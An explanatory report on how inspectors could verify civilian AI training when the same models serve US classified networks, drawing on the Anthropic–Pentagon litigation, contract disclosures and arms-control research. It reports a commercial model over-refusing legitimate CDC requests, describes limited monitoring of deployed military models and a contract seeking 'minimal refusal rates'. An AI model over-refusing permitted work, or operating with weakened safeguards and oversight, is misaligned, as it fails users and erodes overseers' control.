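# Verifying civilian AI development when the same models run on classified networks

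## How one AI model comes to serve both the public and classified networks

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to agreed rules. The rules might require AI companies to declare their largest training runs, keep runs under a certain size, or test models before release. An inspector, perhaps from a national regulator, an international secretariat or another state, would check a company's account against its computers, its records and the model itself.

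Verifying civilian AI development has become harder since 2024, when American defence and intelligence agencies began to use commercial AI models for secret work. The agencies run these models on classified networks, which are government networks for secret information, closed to anyone without a security clearance. The companies that make public chatbots now also supply models for military intelligence analysis. An inspector who asks how a civilian model was developed may therefore be told that the answer would expose a military capability. The credibility of that reply depends largely on how much the civilian and military models have in common, and so on how companies make and deliver them.

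### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text, or token. The weights start out random and come to hold what the model learns in training. The training software runs a passage of text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens.

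Regulators and researchers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication. For the standard design, a usual estimate is six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Designs that use only some of the weights for each token take less. A law can set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a company must declare the run or may not carry it out.

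The base model is the general-purpose model that this main run produces, before the company adapts it for particular customers. Companies usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from the finished weights instead of random ones and normally needs far less computation. A company might fine-tune a model to handle legal documents, improve its Korean, or change what it refuses. Fine-tuning generally changes the values of the weights, often only slightly, but not their number or arrangement. The adapted model therefore stays close to its base, although its file no longer matches the base model's file.

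For practical purposes, a finished model is a file. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone who has the file can fine-tune the model or run it on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. The file does not record how many copies exist or where they went.

### From the training cluster to two kinds of cloud

Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, is the easiest example to follow because a lawsuit put much of the process on the public record. For civilian use, Anthropic or a cloud partner loads the model's weights onto servers in commercial data centres, and customers send requests over the internet. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial Claude: training that makes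 it follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept.

For secret work, a copy of the weights has to sit on machines inside a cloud that the government has cleared. The Pentagon grades these clouds by Impact Level, which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains as follows:

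- Impact Level 6 is the standard that a cloud must meet to process classified data.
- Impact Level 7 is stricter and covers clouds for top secret and other highly sensitive national security information.

Level 5, just below them, is the highest level for information that is sensitive but unclassified.

Anthropic reached classified networks through partners. In November 2024, it teamed up with the data-analytics company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers. A person familiar with the product confirmed that it can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

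The developer can no longer directly observe its model once it runs on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. The usage policy is only a contract term. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the military does with the model. Anthropic could therefore show an inspector the weights it handed over, but it could not say from its own observation what has happened to them since.

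### The American contracts

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The ceiling is the most the government may spend, so it gives little indication of actual spending. The office described a "commercial-first approach", in which the military would adapt existing products instead of commissioning its own.

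The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on the performance and likely future of their models, and the Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on missions and threats to inform the development of their technology. The stated hope was "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. These provisions permit an exchange but do not prove that any particular dataset changed a model. They make it plausible, however, that a company's ordinary development files contain something the Pentagon regards as sensitive, which would give a secrecy claim some basis even for civilian development.

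In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff generative AI on unclassified systems at Level 5. The platform had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to a Pentagon count reported by DefenseScoop. Of the original suppliers, only Anthropic also had models in classified work at that point, and the terms for adding Claude to GenAI.mil set off a dispute that has since reshaped the arrangement.

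### The dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company did not think Claude reliable enough for autonomous killing, and it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, held that no supplier should have a veto over it. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government shut it out of defence contracts, or perhaps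 invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the designation followed. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and that the statute at issue did not support the designation. The court also noted that the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal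 Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the majority read as not requiring hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the act did require it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was deployed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. A US appeals court has thus accepted that the way a company trains a model can constrain military operations. Officials could use that argument to resist an inspector's request for training records. But the court was deciding whom the Pentagon may exclude as a supplier and had no reason to consider whether the records themselves were secret.

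Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials filed in support a week later, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found its reasons afterwards. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News searches up to 3 December found no decision. The California injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts.

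### OpenAI's terms, the May agreements and the move off Claude

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks as the Anthropic talks collapsed, and published its account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on 28 February. In it, OpenAI accepts use for "all lawful purposes" under several conditions. Its models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI operates and can update its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (smaller programs that screen the model's use). It does not supply models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

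On this account, OpenAI can see its model on the classified side, while Anthropic cannot see its own. If the terms work as described, some OpenAI employees know which version runs there, but their clearances would presumably stop them from telling an inspector. Outsiders can check little of this, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the amended contract of 27 February that The Intercept obtained. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

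On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, covering both Level 6 and Level 7 networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to run on those networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department wanted several suppliers after depending on one, and now wanted open-source models as well as proprietary ones. An open model would make an inspector's job slightly easier, because the inspector could download the published weights the military started from without anyone's permission. The inspector still could not see what the military later did to its own copy.

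By 10 September Michael put the move away from Anthropic at about 90% complete, and said that all work on Maven, the Palantir platform the Pentagon uses to organise its intelligence, had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quoted him comparing the newer ChatGPT and Grok models that Maven's users had tried. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. But in the same report, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter said that the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later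 said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, pointed out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor. For some weeks, then, the public had conflicting accounts of which company's model the military was using.

### How far the military versions differ

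Claude Gov is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that "refuse less" when they handle classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are more proficient in certain languages. Their usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court also described how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

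Reports conflict on which restrictions apply to the military's ChatGPT. When OpenAI joined GenAI.mil in February 2026, Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, wrote that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI lifted many of its usual usage restrictions but kept some safeguards. Both could be true if the first report is about the model and the second about the contract, since OpenAI could drop a rule about permitted uses without changing the model's weights, but neither report settles this. According to Albergotti, Google and xAI went further and removed some restrictions in the models themselves. By September, Vincent was describing the models on GenAI.mil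 as "government-tuned", so the platform may have only started with the ordinary ChatGPT.

Even less is publicly known about the classified versions of these other models. OpenAI denies supplying models without safeguards. Two contract documents asked it to minimise refusals, though OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts released by mistake.

None of the reported differences would need a separate main training run. Fine-tuning can change refusals, familiarity with a type of document and, within limits, skill in a language, and a contract can change the rest. The public and military versions are therefore most likely adaptations of one base model. This is an inference, because these descriptions do not include the split point, the moment after which the company changes the civilian and classified versions separately. A company could also fine-tune on classified data after that moment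 without outsiders being able to tell.

### Evidence from other countries

Most of the detail about American practice came out through litigation, and there is much less evidence on other countries. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published, into a military intelligence tool. This is evidence that a public base model was put to military use, but not that a Chinese company supplied the same weights to its public customers and to the army. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that also offers a public assistant. This looks closer to the American pattern, but such an agreement does not by itself establish which weights run on secret networks. British practice is an open question here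 and cannot be inferred from the American record.

### The inspector's two questions

Suppose a company declares a civilian training run and presents the resulting model. The inspector has to settle two things:

1. Was the declared civilian run what the company says it was?
2. Are these the weights it produced?

The first question is about what happened in a data centre: how many chips ran, for how long, on what, and whether the company left out some of the computation. A false answer could hide a run above a compute threshold. The second is about the file containing the model's weights. A company might honestly report a modest training run and present the resulting weights while selling a different, stronger model, or it might present the right weights after fine-tuning away behaviour that the inspector would have caught.

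A classified copy of a civilian model complicates verification. If the military version was built from the declared training run, the logs of that run also record how a military system was made, and the Pentagon may object to their release. If the same data centre also trains or serves models for the government, a full count of its chips would reveal something about that work. An inspector who examines the civilian weights closely also learns a good deal about the classified model if fine-tuning changed it only a little.

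No treaty in force requires a state or company to admit inspectors to an AI training run. The closest existing power is in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, but the Act excludes military systems. UN member states also limited the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which they set up in 2025, to the non-military domain.

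## What an inspection could reveal, and how to judge a secrecy claim

States have refused inspections on grounds of secrecy since at least the arms talks of the 1920s and 1930s. Political scientists have studied when such refusals prevented an agreement and when negotiators got around them. Their evidence comes from warships, missiles and reactors, so it applies only partly to AI, but it still helps an inspector decide how much weight to give a secrecy claim about a civilian model.

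### Why proof of compliance can expose something else

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit arms when doing so would save both sides money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this insufficient, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. In their view, states are reluctant to give that access because inspectors would also learn things that could help the other side in a war.

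They work this out in a mathematical model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. An attempt to arm costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the watching state still notices it with probability τ, which is higher when the first state admits inspectors. Cheating does not pay as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

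S is what the agreement saves the two states compared with a breakdown, and the watching state can use it to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than after a breakdown without them. δ, a number below 1, weights the next period slightly less than the present one. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain after costs.

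With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1.5 and G = 5, the watching state needs about a 49% chance per period of noticing a failed attempt. If arming is slower, so that λ is 0.1, and the other values stay the same, about 18% is enough. Slow, visible weapons therefore need less inspection. The great powers could limit battleships between the wars without inspectors because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction.

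There is also a limit on how much inspection the arming state can accept. If inspectors bring home too much useful information, the watching state may prefer to attack or build up its own forces instead of keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if enough inspection to deter cheating would not reveal so much that the watching state abandons it. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

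How serious the problem is depends on what other secrets are kept at the same site as what is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on them with one where the military owns the sites and the government conceals most of its affairs. An American AI company's data centre would once have been close to the first case. It moves towards the second when the same building starts serving classified customers, even if the civilian training run hasn't changed.

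Three of their historical cases bear directly on how to read a refusal:

- **Iraq.** By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes. The same office ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
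- **Britain.** In the early 1930s the British opposed inspections of their forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low their stocks of war material were. They had a weakness to hide.
- **The Soviet Union.** In the 1980s the Soviet leadership decided that its generals' objections to missile inspections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with military power. Inspections might embarrass the army, but they would hardly change the balance of forces.

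A refusal is thus weak evidence of a violation, and a claim of military harm may be sincere, exaggerated or a cover for embarrassment. The Soviet change of mind helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, a sensor at a missile plant showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Negotiators knew that some violations could still go undetected.

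Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied make up almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries, but they chose the cases, and none involves software. The inspector they consider also works for a potential enemy. A national regulator whose staff hold security clearances would not attack the country it inspects, so the main danger is leaks. A secrecy claim against such a regulator therefore needs a different justification.

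### The "dead zone" and the forecast for AI

Some technologies have been much easier to control than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 weapon technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use by a technology's physical features, how developers build it, where its owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology risks exposing much besides the technology itself.

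The two properties give four combinations, and the historical pattern differed for each:

- **Easy to distinguish, narrow use.** Long-range missiles from the 1970s are the main example. Military missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets on open launch pads, so satellites could tell them apart, and the superpowers agreed on limits.
- **Hard to distinguish, narrow use.** The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. States nevertheless accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, because a look inside a reactor gives away little about the rest of a country's armed forces.
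- **Easy to distinguish, wide use.** For warships, aircraft and tanks, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go.
- **Hard to distinguish, wide use.** Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and that has no verification protocol.

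Some technologies moved between these groups, so the study covers 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe graded these episodes against their own theory and judged that 23 strongly support it, one moderately supports it, and five neither support nor contradict it. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of these is motor vehicles, which states have hardly tried to limit.

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will join this group. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can see inside the system, and states to refuse that access because AI will support so many other capabilities. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, though that would mean responding only after the harm. By 2024 they were applying the forecast to foundation models (large general-purpose models). CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the announcement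 of their Stanford talk, suggests looking instead at how AI will change existing weapon platforms, which governments have a better chance of controlling.

AI was not among the 24 technologies. The selection rules excluded anything that only improves other weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded technologies would have landed in the dead zone. They left these out partly because states had little reason to limit them anyway, so including them would have made the theory look better than it is. The forecast for AI therefore extends the theory to a kind of technology on which they deliberately did not test it.

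The forecast also concerns limits on military AI, so how much it matters for inspecting civilian development depends largely on how the rules treat military work. If a rule requires companies to declare every training run above a compute threshold, the inspector only needs to know how large a run was, not whether it was military or civilian. If the rule exempts military runs, however, the inspector has to establish that an undeclared run really was military.

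Vaynman and Volpe also do not claim that technology settles the matter. They hold politics constant to isolate technology's effect, and Vaynman has since studied politics directly. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, her 2026 book describes how uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

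Better instruments could answer the inspector's question with less intrusion, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that they may also make the problem worse. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a hypothetical agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Records of these details could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for national security work.

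The tools that find a hidden training run in such data can find military secrets in it too. Daley describes what follows as a feedback loop:

1. The inspected country fears what analysts could infer, so it hands over less data.
2. With less data, the other country is less certain about compliance.
3. Better analysis makes up for some of the missing data, but it also makes the remaining data more revealing.
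4. Opponents of the agreement at home point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

The inspected country must also consider that the other side can store the data and analyse it later with stronger AI. Coe and Vaynman's model has fixed values for how much inspectors detect and how much they learn by accident. In Daley's account the two increase together, so the space for agreement can shrink as monitoring improves.

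Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The parties should design monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from the secret, both technically and institutionally, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they see. For an AI run, the output might be a single verified statement that the run stayed below the threshold. Daley calls it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state, and he accepts that some information will always leak.

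Daley offers no measurements for the loop. He builds partly on Coe and Vaynman and on Vaynman and Volpe, so his agreement with them is not independent evidence. The loop would weaken if engineers could improve detection without improving inference, which is roughly what the missile sensor did in 1987. Experiments would have to show whether AI records allow the same separation. A later section covers the first attempts to measure what compliance reports leak.

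### What outsiders can already see

Daley also gives one of the better arguments against pessimism. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and cooling, and fast connections between the machines. He describes it as a reasonably visible industrial event, which can leave evidence before anyone deploys the model. An agreement could start from evidence that states can largely gather for themselves, and then require less access inside the facility.

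This evidence shows activity but not its purpose. A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips are training a chatbot, serving customers or analysing military intelligence. The amount of computation is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. As Daley points out, companies can split a run across firms or countries, find more efficient training methods, or gain new abilities by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

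A second argument applies to the models that companies sell to the public. Anyone with an account, including a foreign military, can measure how well such a model writes software, reads a foreign language or answers chemistry questions. An inspector who repeats these tests seems unlikely to reveal a capability that rivals could not have discovered themselves.

But a public test may understate what the base model can do. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That refusal shows how OpenAI trained or restricted the product, but not how well the underlying model could do the task. A company may also withhold its strongest model from the public. Public access therefore weakens a secrecy claim about the product on sale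 more than one about the base model.

### Judging the claim item by item

A claim that "the model is classified" is too broad to assess, because it covers everything from the date of a training run to the questions an intelligence analyst typed yesterday. An inspector can ask the company or the ministry to answer these questions for each item separately:

1. What exactly would the disclosure reveal, and which military activity would suffer?
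2. Who would receive it: a cleared national regulator, an international secretariat, a rival state or the public?
3. Could that recipient already find it out?
4. Could the inspector get the answer about compliance without it?

A company might refuse to state the total computation of a civilian training run because the military also uses the resulting model. This secrecy claim is weak, because the total would reveal the size of one run but not any military user's activity, and rivals could already test the model on sale. The claim would be much stronger if the inspector wanted hourly logs from a cluster that trains the civilian model and also runs classified work. Those logs could show when military use rose, and the inspector might be able to confirm the total without them.

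The table applies the questions to eight things an inspector might request. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, and a particular case could change them.

| Item | What it would reveal | Who could use it | Already public? | Secrecy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the run; detailed logs also show how fast the company can bring chips into use | Rival companies, foreign defence planners | Partly: outsiders can see large sites and their power supply | Weak for a total, fairly strong for detailed logs |
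| Data sources | Suppliers and collection methods; any Pentagon datasets would hint at military priorities | Rival companies, copyright owners, foreign intelligence | Seldom in detail | Weak for ordinary text, strong for government data |
| Weights | Everything needed to run or alter the model | Any state or criminal group with enough chips | Only for models with published weights | Strong against handing over a copy, weak against a check on the company's own machines |
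| Test results | What the model can do and where it fails | Rival companies, attackers, foreign militaries | Largely discoverable for models on sale | Weak for a public model, stronger before release, strong for classified tasks |
| Refusal behaviour | Which requests the model turns down | Attackers, foreign analysts guessing at military uses | Yes for the public version | Weak for the public version, moderate for the military one |
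| Fine-tuning data | The tasks for which the company or the military adapted the model, and sometimes the documents themselves | Foreign intelligence, rival companies | Rarely | Strong for classified data, weak for whether any of it went into the civilian model |
| Prompts | Current operations and intelligence questions, or the private affairs of ordinary users | Foreign intelligence, blackmailers | No | Strong, and a check on a training run seldom needs them |
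| Compute used by the military | The pace of military work, including peaks around an operation | Foreign intelligence | No | Strong for daily figures, weaker for a wide yearly range |

Most items have a general part that is fairly harmless to disclose and a detailed part that is not, so an inspector can often accept a secrecy claim over the detail and still insist on the rest. For example, a military could reasonably refuse to show the classified documents it used for fine-tuning, but saying whether any of them went into the civilian model would reveal very little. The answer matters a great deal to the inspector, because if any did, the civilian model might contain traces of secret material.

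A rating can also depend on who receives the information. Detailed logs that would help a rival state might do little harm in the hands of a cleared domestic regulator, though a foreign intelligence service could still steal them. The later section on levels of access covers how many people may see which details.

Companies also have non-military reasons for secrecy. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and the case continues. A full list of training sources would interest such plaintiffs. If a company cites national security to withhold the list, the inspector should ask the defence ministry to state in writing which entries it considers secret and why. The company may still have a good case for confidentiality, but it would have to make that case on commercial grounds.

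### Stolen weights

Theft is the only risk in the table that nobody can reverse. If the military version is only lightly adapted from the same base model, a thief who copies the civilian weights also has most of the military version. The thief could probably use the copy to search for inputs that make the model fail, and some of those would likely work against the military version.

The danger is that someone could obtain the weights file. An inspector can check a property of the weights without taking a copy, as long as the inspector works on the company's machines and takes away only the result. The company already keeps copies on many servers to run its public service, so the risk an inspection adds should be compared with the risk the company accepts every day. A company has a poor argument for refusing a carefully supervised check if it protects its weights badly in its ordinary business,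 and a better one if its protection is strong, since even one extra point of access could then matter.

Published weights leave nothing to steal. If the military adapted an open model, the theft argument applies only to the changes it made afterwards.

### Revealed capability

Officials may object that an inspector would learn what the military model can do even if the weights stay safe. The strength of this objection depends on when the inspection takes place and which version the inspector tests. Before a company releases a model, a rival could learn something new from its test results, but after release anyone can reproduce many of them.

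The Pentagon itself pays for early knowledge about AI models. Its 2025 contracts with the AI companies required "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to The Intercept, the companies were to help it understand the risks of future models and avoid strategic surprise. An inspector who sees the results for an unreleased model has the kind of information the Pentagon wanted. The inspector could deal with much of this problem by examining the results early under strict secrecy and publishing a finding only once the model is on sale. But a delay does not help if the company never releases the model.

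Results from military tests are more sensitive, and some must exist if the Pentagon follows its own rules. The contract terms OpenAI published cite a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in realistic environments before deployment. Records of such tests would show where a weapon fails. A foreign inspector checking whether a civilian training run stayed within its declared size has no good reason to see them.

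A ministry may also want to hide that its AI works less well than rivals assume, much as Britain wanted to hide its military weakness in the 1930s. This is a real military interest, since an enemy that overestimates a weapon may be more cautious. But it doesn't justify withholding tests of the public model, because any customer can find that model's weaknesses.

### Secrets inferred from harmless facts

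The hardest secrecy claim to judge is that each item is harmless but the combination is not. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports experts' warnings that AI can assemble scattered facts about a person's location, finances and searches into a full picture of that person's life. Daley applies the same reasoning to states. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, the reports might show when the next model is due.

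A company that runs a shared model might report each week how much of its computing capacity is available for civilian training. The figure contains nothing about the military, but if it drops sharply in the week a conflict begins, and no civilian product explains the drop, an analyst could reasonably guess that military use has gone up.

The argument is sound in principle, but any fact might be the missing piece of some picture, so a ministry could use the argument to withhold everything. An inspector can reasonably ask the ministry to describe the other facts a rival would need, the conclusion the rival could draw, and what the new disclosure adds to information already available. The ministry may have to do this in front of a cleared official, because the explanation can itself be secret. If the ministry can describe a plausible chain of inference, the inspector can ask for a less revealing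 form of the same figure, such as one total a year, and delete the records afterwards. If it cannot, the claim deserves little weight.

### The contract that asked for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon contract papers that The Intercept obtained in 2026 show how a secrecy dispute looks from outside, although the requester was a journalist with no power to inspect anything. The Intercept and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sought final, signed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the released papers is marked as a draft.

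One of them is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labelled P00003. It lists the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver, and defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not describe the tasks or kinds of request that the models should stop refusing. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

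The official explanations changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.
- A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that it might be a draft but was unsure. He promised a full account and then stopped replying.
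- Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.
- OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the wording, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed agreement did not include it. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.
- A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

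The 27 February contract, which extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models. The government blacked out all the text beneath it.

An outsider can be fairly confident that the Pentagon wanted a model that would seldom refuse, because OpenAI said in its own denial that the Pentagon proposed the wording. Special models for national security probably also remained part of the deal in some form, given the heading in the February contract.

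The signature paper makes it possible that OpenAI accepted the phrase for a time, but does not establish this. OpenAI's account would fit if the two sides signed a different text under the same version number. The Pentagon's denial covers "active" contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier, superseded contract had contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial is broader, since the company says it never agreed to such wording. The lawyer's first confirmation counts against both denials, but the lawyer may have relied on the same mistaken file. The Intercept has its own interest because of the copyright case, which it discloses, but that does not change what the documents contain.

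The blacked-out passage is almost no evidence either way. Many of the papers are heavily redacted, and the February contract concerns classified networks, so the government might well have hidden the section regardless of its contents. It may contain the phrase, a softer version of it, or a list of military tasks with no mention of refusals.

The papers give even less information about how the military's model behaves. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean fewer mistaken refusals of legitimate work. Claude Gov may be an example of this, since the blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, citing public and private sources, that it still refused some requests. His account of its monitoring conflicts with the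 later court record, so his description of its refusals should be treated with some caution. A contract can require low refusal rates that the delivered model does not have, and only tests of that model would show how often it refuses.

The four questions help assess the Pentagon's secrecy here. The identity of the military tasks may be a real secret. It is much harder to defend keeping secret whether the signed contract contains three particular words, because the Pentagon has already told the public that it doesn't and has withheld only the evidence. A cleared person whom both sides trust could read the contract and confirm this without revealing anything about the tasks. Releasing the relevant section with only the tasks blacked out would let everyone else confirm it too.

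## Deciding where inspection of a shared model should stop

Judging secrecy claims one item at a time is slow, and a defence ministry that expects a dispute over every log and dataset may prefer to keep inspectors out altogether. A company and its inspector could avoid most of these disputes by agreeing in advance where inspection ends. For a model with a civilian and a classified version, the obvious place is the split point, after which the two versions differ. Inspectors would check everything before the split point, since all of it went into the civilian model. After that, they would check only the civilian version, for as long as it was on sale.

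No law or treaty sets exactly this limit. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar rule on paper since the 1970s, and the EU's AI Act has a rather different one.

### The procedure, with an invented company

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company declares the base model. It gives the inspector the dates and size of the main training run, and states whether any government data went into it.
2. The company publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint of the file, and it lets others detect a later change without seeing the file.
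3. The company records each copy it hands to a government customer, with the date and the kind of network.
4. Anyone who trains a copy further reports this once the training passes an agreed amount.

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a model called Tern, sells it to the public and supplies it to its own country's defence ministry. The inspector is a national regulator. Four months after delivery, Larkfield's declaration might look like this:

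| Entry | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Base model | Tern, 300 billion weights |
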